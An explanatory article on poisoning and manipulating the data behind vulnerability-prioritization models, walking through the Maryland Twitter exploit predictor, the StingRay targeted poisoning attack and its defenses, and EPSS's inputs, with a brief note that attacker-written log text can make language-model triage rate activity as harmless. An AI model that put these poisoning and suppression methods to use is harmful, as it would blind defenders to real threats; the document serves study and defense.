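# How attackers can manipulate the data that AI uses to rank security threats

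## How defenders decide what to fix and investigate first

In computer security, prioritization means ranking software flaws and alerts to decide which ones to work on first. Most organizations have more of both than their staff can handle. Many used to rank them by hand or by a fixed formula. Statistical models now do much of the ranking, and language models do a growing share. All of these methods depend on data from outside the organization, such as databases of flaws, published attack code, social media posts, sensor records, samples of malicious software and reports on criminal groups. Attackers can write or shape some of that data. They also have a motive to tamper with it, since a flaw stays useful to them as long as defenders leave it near the bottom of the list. Since at least 2015, researchers have been testing whether such tampering works.

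### More flaws than anyone can fix

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier of a known software flaw, and security staff also use the term for the flaw itself. MITRE, a US nonprofit, publishes the master list. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports that MITRE added 25,068 entries in 2022. The paper is by the developers of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public model that estimates daily how likely each CVE is to be exploited in the next 30 days. New entries totaled 48,150 in 2025. On November 13, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, showed 97,664 the next morning.

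Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the 2026 increase in CVEs to AI tools that search code for flaws. Anthropic's search program accounts for little of it (442 CVEs by November 9, about 0.5% of the year's total). The rest comes from many researchers and firms running their own tools. FIRST, the industry forum that publishes EPSS, had expected about 66,000 CVEs in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

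Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. Jacobs and colleagues matched 192,035 published CVEs against sensor records from July 2016 to December 2022 and found attack activity against 12,243 of them, or 6.4%. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws newly confirmed as exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months. The percentages differ partly because they measure different things. The 6.4% covers six and a half years and counts any attempt that sensors detected, successful or not. The 1.4% covers only six months, and the 495 flaws include some published earlier. Evidence of exploitation often arrives months or years after publication, so nobody yet knows what share of the 2026 flaws attackers will eventually use. So far, the number of newly exploited flaws has grown much more slowly than the number of published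 CVEs, rising 10% over the previous half-year compared with 45%.

Fixing a flaw usually means installing an update, which someone has to test first and which may take a service offline. Kenna Security and Cyentia, whose data Jacobs and colleagues cite, tracked hundreds of companies and found that the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws in a month, while a quarter fixed less than 6.6%. Those figures date from 2022, when about a quarter as many new CVEs appeared each year as now. More recent evidence shows no sign of improvement, even for the most urgent flaws. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations in 2025 and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited ones, down from 38% a year earlier, as CyberScoop reported. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organization also had 16 of these flaws to fix,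 up from 11, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

Attackers have become faster. Garrity put the median time from a flaw's publication to confirmed exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. For 23% of the exploited flaws, attacks began on or before the day of publication. A ranking of published flaws could not have helped the first victims of those attacks, but it could still help everyone the attackers had not yet reached.

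### Severity, confirmed attacks and prediction

The most widely used method ranks flaws by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard that scores each flaw from 0 to 10. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), an assessor records how an attacker would reach the flaw, how complex the attack is, whether a user has to do something, and how much the attack would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fixed formula turns those answers into the score, and 9.0 or above counts as critical.

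CVSS measures how bad an attack would be but not how likely it is. Jacobs and colleagues add that only the basic part of the score is widely available, and that this part does not change when somebody publishes working attack code. In the standard example, which Mertens (2026) gives in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, an unexploited flaw in obscure software with a score of 9.8 is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using now.

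The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also cut back on scoring vulnerabilities. It used to aim to analyze every CVE for its National Vulnerability Database, adding details such as a severity score, but in April 2026 it announced that it would select CVEs by risk because of the volume. The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the organization that issued the CVE number has already supplied one. That organization is often the software's maker. Fewer scores now get a second assessment, though the change gives attackers no direct access to them.

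Defenders can also start with flaws that attackers have already used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws confirmed to have been exploited in attacks on real systems. The catalog is selective, and some exploited flaws are added late or never. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines on the internet to observe who attacks them, and in the first half of 2026 it recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws it counted as newly exploited. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61 when Garrity wrote. A team that patched from the catalog alone would have had no prompt to fix the other 49. Prediction models such as EPSS are meant to help with flaws that are likely to be attacked or already under attack but lack official confirmation.

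Practitioners combine KEV, EPSS, and CVSS. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *What vulnerability prioritization looks like when KEV, EPSS, and CVSS disagree*, Joye Purser of the data security company Cohesity recommends putting actively exploited flaws first, then ranking by likelihood of exploitation, then by severity, and adjusting for how exposed and important the affected machine is. CISA's June 2026 directive to US federal agencies follows a similar logic. It directs agencies to check whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control.

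Outsiders can alter some of these inputs much more easily than others. Defenders know firsthand whether a server faces the internet, but the likelihood of exploitation is an estimate based on public evidence, some of it from sites where anyone can post. An attacker's leverage is the part of a model's inputs that the attacker can change, and it varies between ranking systems.

Different systems also score the same flaw differently, even without manipulation. Koscinski and colleagues compared how four scoring systems, including CVSS and EPSS, rated 600 flaws from four months of Microsoft's regular security updates. They found very low agreement, and the systems did not share a common set of top-ranked flaws. Defenders would therefore have trouble spotting a manipulated score by comparing it with the others.

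### The other queue: alerts

Alerts form a second queue. Security tools collect telemetry, which is data such as logs from networks and machines, and raise an alert when something in it resembles an attack. An analyst then checks the surrounding records to decide whether the alert is real, which security teams call triage. In a survey of more than 600 security professionals that Koscinski and colleagues cite, 63% could not act on the large number of alerts they received, and 67% felt they lacked the time to deal with every flaw. Organizations have begun to use language models for the first reading of alerts.

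Both queues draw on threat intelligence, the reports and data feeds about attackers, their tools and the flaws they use. A report that a ransomware gang has adopted a certain flaw is a reason to patch it sooner, and a feed of network addresses that attackers control is a reason to open an alert that mentions one of them. This information comes from many sources. Garrity counted 79 that were first to report the exploitation of at least one flaw in the first half of 2026. The security companies Patchstack and CrowdSec led with 70 and 64 flaws, and CISA was first for 19.

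Unlike the patching queue, the alert queue relies on telemetry that intruders partly generate themselves, including the names of the programs they run, their commands, and the contents of their web requests. Attackers therefore need no special access to put text in front of whoever reads the logs.

The two queues can also affect each other. Mertens, who writes for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer monitoring service, published a script that looks up the EPSS score whenever a monitoring tool finds a known flaw on a machine. It uses the score to set the resulting alert's urgency: low under 10%, medium from 10%, high from 50% and critical from 90%. With this script, anything that distorts the public score can also distort the alert's urgency.

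### Features, labels and three ways in

A statistical ranking model learns from past cases. For each case, its developers record features, which are the inputs the model uses to make a prediction, and a label, which is the answer it learns to predict. For a software flaw, the features might include the product's maker, the flaw's age and whether attack code is public, and the label is "exploited" or "not exploited". For a malware detector, the features describe a file and the label is "malicious" or "harmless". In training, the developers search for the rule that best predicts the labels from the features. They then apply that rule to new cases whose labels are not yet known.

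Labels can be wrong because they depend on what was observed. The labels for EPSS, for example, come from networks of sensors that detect attempted attacks, so a flaw that attackers use only where there are no sensors is recorded in the training data as unexploited.

Two measures of how well the resulting ranking works are precision, the share of flagged items that are real threats, and recall, the share of real threats that the model flags. Suppose a team has 1,000 open flaws and can fix 150 of them, and attackers will exploit 50 of the 1,000. If the team picks at random, it will on average fix 7 or 8 of the 50, for a precision of 5% and a recall of 15%. A ranking that places 30 of the 50 in the top 150 has a precision of 20% and a recall of 60%. Four out of five fixes would still go to flaws that nobody was going to attack, but the team would fix four times as many of the flaws that attackers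 would exploit as it would by picking at random.

An attacker's data can enter at three points, two of which are the features and labels used in training. Altering either so that a model learns something false is called poisoning. If the signs that usually accompany real threats also start to appear with many harmless items, the model will give those signs less weight everywhere after its next round of training. If a malicious file is labeled harmless, the model learns that similar files are harmless.

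The remaining point of attack is the live input, the data about the item that the model is judging now. The attacker changes this data without altering the model, for instance by adding to the public discussion of one flaw or choosing the text that will appear in one log entry. This usually works faster than poisoning the training data but affects fewer items. The effect appears the next time the model scores the item and fades when the data returns to normal. Poisoned data has to survive until the developers retrain the model and has to make up enough of the training set to matter, but it can then affect many items for as long as the model stays in use. The same data can serve as both live input and poison, since evidence that counts toward a flaw's score this week may be in the training set next year.

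Language models don't fit the scheme as neatly. An organization that uses one for triage has often done no training itself and doesn't supply a table of features. The model reads the alert or report as text, so the obvious way for an attacker to manipulate it is through that live input.

### Moving a threat down the list

Attackers can make a real threat rank lower than it should (suppression) or make an item rank higher than it should (inflation). Inflation on its own mostly wastes the defender's time. It becomes more serious when attackers use it for crowding out, which means inflating other items until the defender no longer has time to handle a real threat.

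If the same team has 1,000 open flaws and can fix 150 a month, close to the median rate that Kenna and Cyentia measured, a dangerous flaw ranked 120th gets fixed this month. If an attacker inflates the scores of 40 lower-ranked flaws so that they rank above it, it drops to 160th and does not get fixed this month. The dangerous flaw and its score have not changed, so a defender who watched only that score would not notice the manipulation.

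The number of inflated flaws needed to crowd out a threat depends on the threat's original rank. If a team fixes only the top 150 flaws, it takes 31 inflated flaws to push out a threat ranked 120th and 141 to push out one ranked 10th. Crowding out therefore works best against threats that the ranking had already underrated. It also depends on the team having a fixed capacity. A team that promises to fix everything above a certain score will still have the dangerous flaw on its list, though the list will be longer and the team may take longer to reach it. Even without an attacker, each new CVE that scores above an old one moves the old one down a place.

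An attacker who can add data but cannot delete what others publish will find it harder to lower a flaw's score directly than to raise it. Much of the evidence used to rank flaws consists of counts and yes-or-no entries, such as whether attack code exists, whether a sensor has recorded an attempt, and whether people are discussing the flaw. More of this evidence usually indicates more danger, so adding to it tends to raise the score. To lower the score, the attacker would have to remove a researcher's code, a security company's report or a sensor network's records, which are stored in accounts and on machines that belong to other people, often in several places at once.

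Attackers can hide a threat more easily when adding data can make it look less serious. A malware detector may treat certain file contents as signs of legitimate software, and a language model may rate activity as less suspicious because a sentence in a log explains it away. Attackers can also poison training data so that a model treats a warning sign as neutral. They can avoid creating evidence by using a flaw sparingly and publishing nothing about it. This requires no access to anyone's data, and it makes the flaw look like the great majority that nobody ever attacks.

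## Two tests on a predictor that read Twitter, 2015 and 2018

Researchers at the University of Maryland were among the first to test how far false data could distort this kind of prediction. In 2015 Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras, in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, described a program that analyzed posts on Twitter (now X) to work out which newly published flaws attackers were already using. They also simulated attacks on the program. Three years later Suciu, Dumitras and several others attacked a rebuilt copy, this time aiming only to make it miss one chosen flaw. In both tests, the researchers added false tweets to their own stored data and posted nothing on Twitter.

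### How the predictor worked

Sabottke and colleagues collected tweets from February 2014 to January 2015 and found 287,717 that mentioned a CVE number. They excluded flaws published before the collection began, because they had missed the early discussion of those, which left 5,865 flaws. About 32,000 accounts had posted the tweets. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, drew more than 25,000 tweets, while the median flaw drew 14.

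The labels came from the antivirus company Symantec. The researchers recorded a flaw as exploited if Symantec named it in the description of a detection signature, a pattern its products use to recognize attacks. Only 77 flaws (1.3%) qualified. Symantec had no security product for Linux, so the labels tended to miss attacks on Linux. For example, the 77 do not include a Linux flaw known as Futex, which attackers used in 2014.

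The predictor used 67 features for each flaw. Of these, 31 recorded words in the tweets about it, and 12 described the Twitter traffic, such as the number of tweets and the average age of the accounts. Another seven came from the CVSS score and 17 from vulnerability databases. In principle, Twitter users could therefore influence 43 features, but they had no direct way to change the other 24.

The researchers chose the words from 1,000 candidates by calculating each one's mutual information with the label, which measures how much knowing whether a word appears reduces uncertainty about whether the flaw is exploited. They kept the 38 words that passed a minimum score, then removed seven by hand because some words referred only to a few famous flaws of 2014 and would soon stop being useful.

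The predictor was a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and flags the flaw as exploited if the total passes a threshold. Training sets the weights so that exploited and unexploited flaws fall on opposite sides of the threshold with as wide a gap as possible.

For comparison, Sabottke and colleagues used the CVSS score alone, treating every flaw above a cut-off as exploited. Precision stayed below 9% at every cut-off. They then simulated live use of the Twitter predictor by training ten copies on random halves of the data and feeding them tweets one at a time. At the setting they chose, precision was 45%, and the predictor recognized exploited flaws a median of two days before Symantec's first signature. It flagged Heartbleed three hours after the first tweet about it, while attack traffic first appeared 21 hours after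 the flaw became public. For about a fifth of the exploited flaws, the first tweet came after the signature, so no early warning was possible.

The 45% figure has errors in both directions. Some flaws counted as false alarms were probably real threats that Symantec did not cover, which makes the predictor look worse than it was. Results improved when the researchers used only Microsoft and Adobe products, which Symantec covered well. But they also mixed flaws from the whole year in training and testing, so the predictor could learn from later flaws to judge earlier ones, which could make it look better than it was. They acknowledged this and explained that one year of data was too little to split by date.

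Later studies found weaknesses in this kind of research. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) showed that earlier work on exploit prediction had broken principles of sound evaluation, which affected the results. It concluded that models based only on the US government's vulnerability database and social media were unlikely to be useful in practice. Using five years of data, *Evaluating the Performance of Twitter-based Exploit Detectors* (2020) found that labels from a single vendor bias a model toward certain flaws, and that performance depends on choosing the right amount of past data. Research on the general approach continued despite these criticisms, and *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) places the Twitter predictor in the line of research that led to EPSS.

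### Three simulated attackers

Sabottke and colleagues assumed that an attacker could learn how their predictor worked, because the tweets and labels were public and anybody could repeat the calculation that picked out the useful words. They called the predictor a "security system without secrets" and argued that it was protected because an attacker could add tweets but could not remove other people's, including reports from victims. They then simulated three attackers of increasing strength, whose tweets entered both the training data and the test data.

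The weakest attacker knew nothing about the predictor and posted tweets that paired random CVE numbers with random security terms. Even with a million such tweets, precision did not fall below 50%. This figure is not comparable with the 45% precision from the live simulation, a separate experiment where tweets arrived one at a time and the researchers had accepted more false alarms in return for speed.

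A stronger attacker, who knew the features and labels, posted tweets until the discussion of unexploited flaws used nearly the same words as the discussion of exploited ones. The predictor's precision settled at about 30%.

The strongest attacker also ran accounts whose follower and friend counts looked like those of genuine users. The researchers assumed that even this attacker could not change when an account was created or whether Twitter had verified it. Precision fell to about 20% with more than 300,000 false tweets, which is more than all the genuine tweets that mentioned a CVE number during the year of collection.

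Tweeting in volume would not have cost an attacker much. In February 2015 the researchers found about 15,000 ready-made accounts on sale for less than $300 in total. But these accounts have few followers, and a simple filter on user profiles could remove them. Accounts that pass for real users cost more or take longer to build up, so the researchers modeled copying user statistics as a separate, more expensive attack.

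Even under the strongest attack, the predictor's precision stayed above that of the CVSS-only method. Sabottke and colleagues attribute this to the features that did not come from Twitter. When tweets about exploited and unexploited flaws look the same, the predictor can still use the severity scores and database entries.

### Why falling precision is weak evidence of hiding

Suppose a predictor flags 50 flaws and 25 of them are really exploited, so its precision is 50%. An attack could lower that to 20% in two ways. The predictor might flag 125 flaws, including the same 25, in which case the attacker has only added 75 false alarms. Or it might still flag 50 flaws, of which only 10 are exploited, so 15 real threats have disappeared from the list. Precision is the same in both cases, but recall falls only in the second. The researchers reported only precision for the poisoned predictor.

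The copying attacks made the two groups of flaws look alike, so they probably caused both inflation and suppression to some degree. But the published numbers aren't enough to work out how many real threats the predictor missed. Even recall would only describe exploited flaws as a group. An attacker with a working exploit for one flaw cares whether the predictor flags that flaw, and it could still do so after a large drop in average performance. The 2015 experiment is therefore better evidence for inflation, and for the crowding out that may follow, than for the suppression of a chosen flaw.

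### Trusting fewer accounts

The researchers also looked for a defense. They ranked Twitter users by the share of their CVE tweets that concerned exploited flaws and by how many of the exploited flaws they had covered. Automated accounts that tweet about every new CVE scored badly on the first measure, and the thousands of people who tweeted only about the most famous flaws scored badly on the second. Security researchers did well, as did computer repair technicians who posted about the latest viruses in their shops.

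When Sabottke and colleagues restricted the predictor to the most informative 20% of users, its precision was about the same as before. They could therefore ignore most accounts, including any new ones an attacker might create, without hurting performance. In *Predicting Vulnerability Exploits With Twitter Analytics*, a plain-language account of the research, Dumitraș put the number of users worth listening to at 4,335 and considered it feasible to maintain such a list. He also judged that random noise and copied wording did limited damage. That seems generous for copied wording, since a precision of 30% means that seven of every ten flags are wrong.

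The 2015 paper points out that if the predictor depends on a short list of a few thousand trusted users, an attacker gains more by hijacking one of their accounts. The researchers measured the trusted list's performance on genuine tweets only. They did not repeat the three attacks on the restricted predictor, so its resistance to them is a reasonable but untested expectation.

### What an attacker knows and what an attacker can change

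Experiments on poisoned models often assume an attacker with unrealistic knowledge or control. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a way to state these assumptions openly. Their FAIL model describes an attacker on four scales:

- **Features:** which of the model's inputs the attacker knows about.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning method and its settings.
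- **Instances:** how many of the training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which of the features the attacker can change.

Features, algorithm and instances describe what an attacker knows. An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge has to practice on an imperfect copy of the model, and what works on the copy may not work on the real one. Leverage is the attacker's power to change the data, and knowledge cannot make up for a lack of it. An attacker may know exactly how much weight a model gives to the CVSS score but be unable to alter that score.

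The same paper shows why the distinction matters, using a detector of malicious Android apps. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, attempts to hide a particular malicious app succeeded 50% of the time. When the attacker knew only 20% of the features, 3% succeeded. The attacker would not have realized this, because 79% worked on the practice copy of the detector. Limited leverage helped the defender less, with success falling from 50% to 32% when a fully informed attacker could change only about 40% of the features.

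Developers of a Twitter predictor can do little to keep its features secret, because the underlying data is public. Their main built-in protection is the part of the data that outsiders cannot create or change.

### An attempt to hide one flaw

Suciu and colleagues designed a poisoning attack called StingRay and tested it on four systems, including a rebuilt version of the Twitter predictor. In their scenario, an attacker has developed an exploit for a published flaw and wants the predictor to miss it so that potential victims get no early warning. The attacker cannot delete other people's tweets, edit the vulnerability databases or decide which flaws count as exploited.

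StingRay therefore works through other flaws. The attacker picks flaws that resemble the target but have no known exploit, and posts tweets that make their Twitter features look more like the target's. These flaws keep their correct label, "not exploited". When the developers retrain the predictor on these examples, it learns that the features they share with the target are harmless, and it may stop flagging the target.

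Attackers of this kind of predictor have an advantage because their tweets do not change a flaw's label, which depends on whether an exploit exists. For malware detectors, the label depends on the file itself, so an attacker who alters a harmless app too much risks having it labeled malicious. In the paper's Android test, the antivirus engines on the file-checking service VirusTotal still passed 89% of the altered apps.

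The rebuilt predictor was also a linear classifier, with 72 features. Its data covered 4,140 flaws, of which 268 counted as positive. Unlike in 2015, a positive label meant that somebody had published exploit code, whether or not anyone had used it in an attack. The researchers trained the predictor on 60% of the flaws and tested it on the rest. They simulated 1,932 attacks, each aimed at one flaw, and assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the features, the algorithm and the training data. Each attack could alter the records of at most 20 other flaws.

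The attack hid its target in 6% of cases. It altered an average of seven records, which is about 0.3% of the training set.

Suciu and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the features that the attacker could not change. In a linear classifier, every feature adds to or subtracts from a total score. Suppose a flaw needs a score of 4 to be flagged, and the tweets about it contribute 2 and the database features 5. Even if poisoning removes the tweets' contribution, the flaw scores 5 and is still flagged. If the database features contribute only 3, the same poisoning hides the flaw. The attack also needs enough other flaws that resemble the target, for example in the same product or of the same type. When there were few, the attacker needed to alter more records and reached the limit of 20 before succeeding.

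When the attack did work, the developers would have had trouble noticing. The paper measures side effects with a performance ratio, the poisoned model's performance divided by the clean model's. For the exploit predictor, the ratio was 1.00, so the usual check on a set of test flaws would have shown no change. The target's own entry contained nothing false. The few altered flaws had correct labels, and each resembled the target in only some respects. By contrast, the strongest attack of 2015 used hundreds of thousands of tweets and visibly damaged the predictor.

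The 6% is also an upper estimate in some respects, because the simulated attacker had full knowledge and could copy the target's record, including what people had tweeted about it. A real attacker poisoning the training data in advance would have to guess how other people would describe a flaw not yet seen in use. But a larger limit on altered records might have allowed more attacks to succeed.

### The same attack on a predictor of data breaches

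Suciu and colleagues also tested StingRay on a system that predicts which organizations will suffer a data breach. The system uses signs of trouble that are visible from outside, such as misconfigured servers and blacklists of network addresses that have sent spam or attacks. The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. The data covered 2,292 organizations, 382 of them labeled as breached based on Verizon's breach reports.

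In this scenario, the attacker plans to break into one organization and wants the system to keep rating it as safe even after its addresses start to appear on blacklists. The attacker gets other organizations with no reported breach blacklisted too, so the model learns that blacklisting is only a weak sign of a breach. The attacker could change the blacklist features this way but not, for example, the size of an organization's network.

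Across 2,002 simulated attacks, 34% succeeded, with an average of 18 altered records and a performance ratio of 0.98. Attackers who could influence only a limited number of the blacklist features succeeded 5% of the time, while those with more leverage succeeded 63%. Since the model and the data were the same for both groups, this is the paper's clearest evidence that leverage can decide whether such an attack works. It also makes leverage a better explanation for the 6% on the exploit predictor than a peculiarity of the Twitter data.

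### Three ways to clean the training data

The researchers then tried to undo the successful attacks with three defenses, each of which removes suspicious records before training.

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a method from spam filter research, trains the model with and without each record and discards the records that noticeably reduce overall performance. It did not undo any attack on the exploit predictor, because StingRay selects records that do little general damage. RONI also needs many training runs, and on the breach predictor it did not finish in the time allowed.

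The researchers developed a variant, target-aware RONI (tRONI), that measures how much each record contributes to one particular wrong prediction. This suits an attack on one target better, but the defender must already know which prediction was wrong. tRONI could therefore help investigate an attack afterward but could not give advance warning.

The micromodels defense splits the training data into time periods and trains a small model on each. The models vote on which records look suspicious. The defense assumes that an attack is brief and so affects only a few of the models.

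The table shows how many successful attacks each defense undid and how much of the clean model's performance remained.

| Defense | Exploit predictor: attacks undone | Exploit predictor: performance left | Breach predictor: attacks undone | Breach predictor: performance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RONI | 0% | 97% | did not finish | did not finish |
| tRONI | 40% | 67% | 20% | 96% |
| Micromodels | 0% | 33% | 55% | 91% |

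The Micromodels method did worst on the exploit predictor. It correctly identified the poisoned records but also marked many of the genuine positive examples as suspicious. These were already scarce, and without them the predictor lost two-thirds of its performance and still missed the targets. The method worked better on the breach predictor, whose features are mostly records of activity over time and can be divided more evenly into periods.

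A defender of the exploit predictor would do better to leave the poisoned records in place than to use tRONI. The attack hid 6% of its targets, so undoing 40% of those cases would uncover only two or three of every 100 flaws under attack, but the predictor would lose a third of its performance on all flaws. Suciu and colleagues add that attackers could adapt to tRONI by choosing records that each have even less effect.

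### A larger rebuild in 2021

The models in both experiments were small and simple, and they learned from a few thousand flaws. Suciu (2021), in *Data-Driven Techniques for Vulnerability Assessments*, a doctoral dissertation at Maryland, repeated the work on a much larger scale, with 1.4 million tweets about 52,551 flaws from 2014 to 2019. Suciu used several sources instead of Symantec alone to label flaws as exploited in the wild, and 3.6% of the flaws had that label. The predictor was still linear, but Suciu trained it only on older flaws and tested it on later ones, which removed the main weakness of the 2015 evaluation.

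Under this stricter test, the predictor found half of the exploited flaws with 32% precision, a median of five days before the security company Fortinet had signatures for them. It relied heavily on tweets. Suciu compared groups of features by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds. A perfect predictor scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.04 here. The words in tweets scored 0.39 on their own, compared with 0.11 for the vulnerability databases.

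This dependence made the new predictor easier to damage. A million random tweets had not pushed precision below 50% in 2015, but in 2021, 10,000 random tweets cut the area under the curve from 0.35 to 0.20. Suciu explains that the new predictor recorded only whether a word appeared in any tweet about a flaw, so a single false tweet could change a feature, and random tweets sometimes contained useful words by chance. When the attacker copied the words and user statistics of genuine discussions, performance fell close to that of a predictor without Twitter features.

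StingRay also did better if it could alter more records. Suciu ran 289 attacks for each of eight settings, again with a fully informed attacker. The results depended mostly on how many flaws the attacker altered and how many of the target's features each altered flaw copied.

| Flaws altered | Features copied per flaw | Attacks that hid the target | Average performance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7–8% | 99% |
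| 100 | 50 | 10% | 97% |
| 500 | 10 | 23–24% | 95% |
| 500 | 50 | 53–56% | 87% |

The 2021 result for 100 altered flaws is close to the 6% of 2018, and the attacks were similar in size. The 2018 limit of 20 flaws equaled about 0.8% of the training set. The smallest training set in 2021 had roughly 16,000 flaws, so 100 altered flaws made up at most 0.6% of a training set, and 500 made up about 3%. The low success rate in 2018 was therefore partly a result of the researchers' limit, and it is not a general estimate of how hard it is to hide a flaw from a predictor that reads social media.

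The more successful attacks were easier to detect. Attacks using 500 flaws and 50 copied features reduced the predictor's performance by an average of 13%, which its developers might notice in routine testing. An attacker would also have to wait for the false tweets to take effect. Suciu's predictor was retrained every six months and left out flaws published in the previous year, because evidence of exploitation can take that long to appear. The simulation inserted the false tweets directly into the data, so it did not test whether an attacker could post them early enough to affect the predictor's training.

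Suciu concluded that the best protection was to limit how many flaws an attacker could affect, and again considered trusting fewer accounts. Training on only the most informative 10% of users, about 13,900 accounts, gave an area under the curve of 0.32, compared with 0.31 for all users. An attacker would have to take over trusted accounts or earn a place on the list by posting early, accurate reports about exploited flaws, which would improve the predictor in the meantime. As in 2015, the restricted version was tested only on genuine tweets, so the dissertation does not show how much harder the restriction would make StingRay.

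## The Exploit Prediction Scoring System and an attempt to move one of its scores

The Maryland predictors were research prototypes, but EPSS scores are public and many organizations act on them. Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, says more than 120 vendors use it. Suciu also co-wrote the 2023 paper on EPSS, so the EPSS developers knew the Maryland results. In December 2024 a data scientist used false evidence to try to raise the live score of one old flaw, and the score rose slightly. How much that matters depends on how the model works and which of its inputs outsiders can change.

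### From a public formula to boosted trees

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) presented the original version as a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet. It estimated the probability that attackers would use a flaw within a year of the flaw's publication. The researchers fitted it to 25,159 flaws from 2016 to 2018, of which attackers had used 921 in that time. Its 16 inputs were seven software makers, six properties of the flaw, two entries about exploit code, and the number of references (links to advisories and other pages) in the flaw's CVE record.

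The method, logistic regression, gives every input a fixed weight. The total starts at −6.18, and each input that applies to the flaw adds its weight. The probability is then 1/(1 + e^(−total)). For BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's remote desktop software, the sum was:

| Input | Added to the total |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −6.18 |
| Microsoft product | +2.44 |
| Exploit code published | +1.50 |
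| Exploit code built into an attack toolkit | +2.00 |
| Ten references | +2.42 |
| Attackers can run code remotely | +0.80 |
| Total | 2.98 |

A total of 2.98 gives a probability of 95%. Without the two entries about exploit code, the total would be −0.52 and the probability 37%.

Anyone could do this calculation, including an attacker who wanted to know how changing the evidence would affect the score. But the evidence was hard to change, because the exploit entries came from Exploit-DB, an archive of attack code, and three attack toolkits, and the formula used no social media. The developers kept later versions of the model private but added sources where anyone can post, which made the evidence easier to change.

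Version 2 replaced the formula in February 2022. Security staff had told the developers that a one-year forecast was of little use for planning the next round of updates, so the new version forecast the next 30 days. The number of inputs rose to 1,164, and the developers switched to gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a flaw, such as whether exploit code is public, and each path through the questions ends in a number. Training builds the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. To score a flaw, the program adds the numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a probability.

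This makes the effect of any one input harder to predict. Published exploit code always added 1.50 to the total in the 2019 formula, but in a set of trees it may add a lot for a flaw that attackers can reach remotely and almost nothing for one they cannot. Scores also tend to move in steps. For example, a flaw's age increases every day, but it affects the score only when it crosses a threshold that some tree uses to separate old flaws from new ones.

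Version 3 followed in March 2023, with 1,477 inputs. Jacobs and colleagues tested it on attacks recorded in December 2022, after the period that the training data covered. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.78, compared with 0.43 for version 2, 0.30 for version 1 and 0.05 for the CVSS score. A team that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the flaws under attack, but only by fixing 58% of all published flaws. With version 3 it could have reached the same coverage by fixing 7.3%.

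Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* explains that version 3 had lost a little accuracy over two years, and that version 4, released in March 2025, also learned from records of malware and from detections on individual computers. The company compared version 4 with CVSS rather than with version 3. Fixing every flaw that CVSS rated 7 or higher would have meant working on 50.7% of all flaws and would have covered 74.6% of those attacked in the next month. EPSS reached about the same coverage with 6% of flaws.

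Version 5 came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a test from May 2026, 23% higher than version 4's 0.514 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025. Comparing these scores with the 0.78 from 2022 does not show whether the model has become better or worse, because the developers had since changed what they counted as an attack and were scoring far more flaws.

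### What changes a score from one day to the next

The developers train the model by pairing what was known about each flaw on a past date with attacks recorded by sensors, which have blind spots and which outsiders can try to fool. To produce the daily scores, the program updates the information about each flaw and runs it through the trained model, without the records of recent attacks.

FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons for leaving those records out. Security companies sell the data, and a public score that jumped whenever they saw an attack would reveal some of it. The developers also tried including past attacks and found that the model came to depend on them and gave very low scores to flaws with no recorded attack, including any that the sensors had missed.

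A burst of attack traffic therefore cannot raise today's EPSS score directly. It can raise it indirectly if people start writing about the attacks or if CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalog, which is one of the inputs. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* explains that the developers treat KEV as information about a flaw, not as a label, because it records only the date of the listing. They let the model learn whether a listing makes attacks more likely, because attackers notice it, or less likely, because defenders install the update.

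Empirical Security also sells a separate model that does use recent attack records. It has 2,823 inputs, and sensor data can directly change the scores customers receive.

### Who controls the 1,477 inputs

Version 3 is the most recent version with a published list of inputs, and it was in use during the 2024 experiment. The table sorts those inputs by who can change them.

| Inputs | Number | Who can change them |
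|---|---|---|
| Exploit code on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 1 | Anyone with an account |
| Number of tweets in the past 7, 30 and 90 days | 3 | Anyone with an account |
| Exploit code in Exploit-DB or the Metasploit toolkit | 2 | The maintainers, who review what others submit |
| Checks for the flaw in four security testing tools | 4 | The tools' developers |
| Presence in KEV or on lists kept by Google and Trend Micro | 3 | CISA, Google and Trend Micro |
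| Wording of the description, and number and type of references | 164 | The organizations that issue CVE numbers, and NIST |
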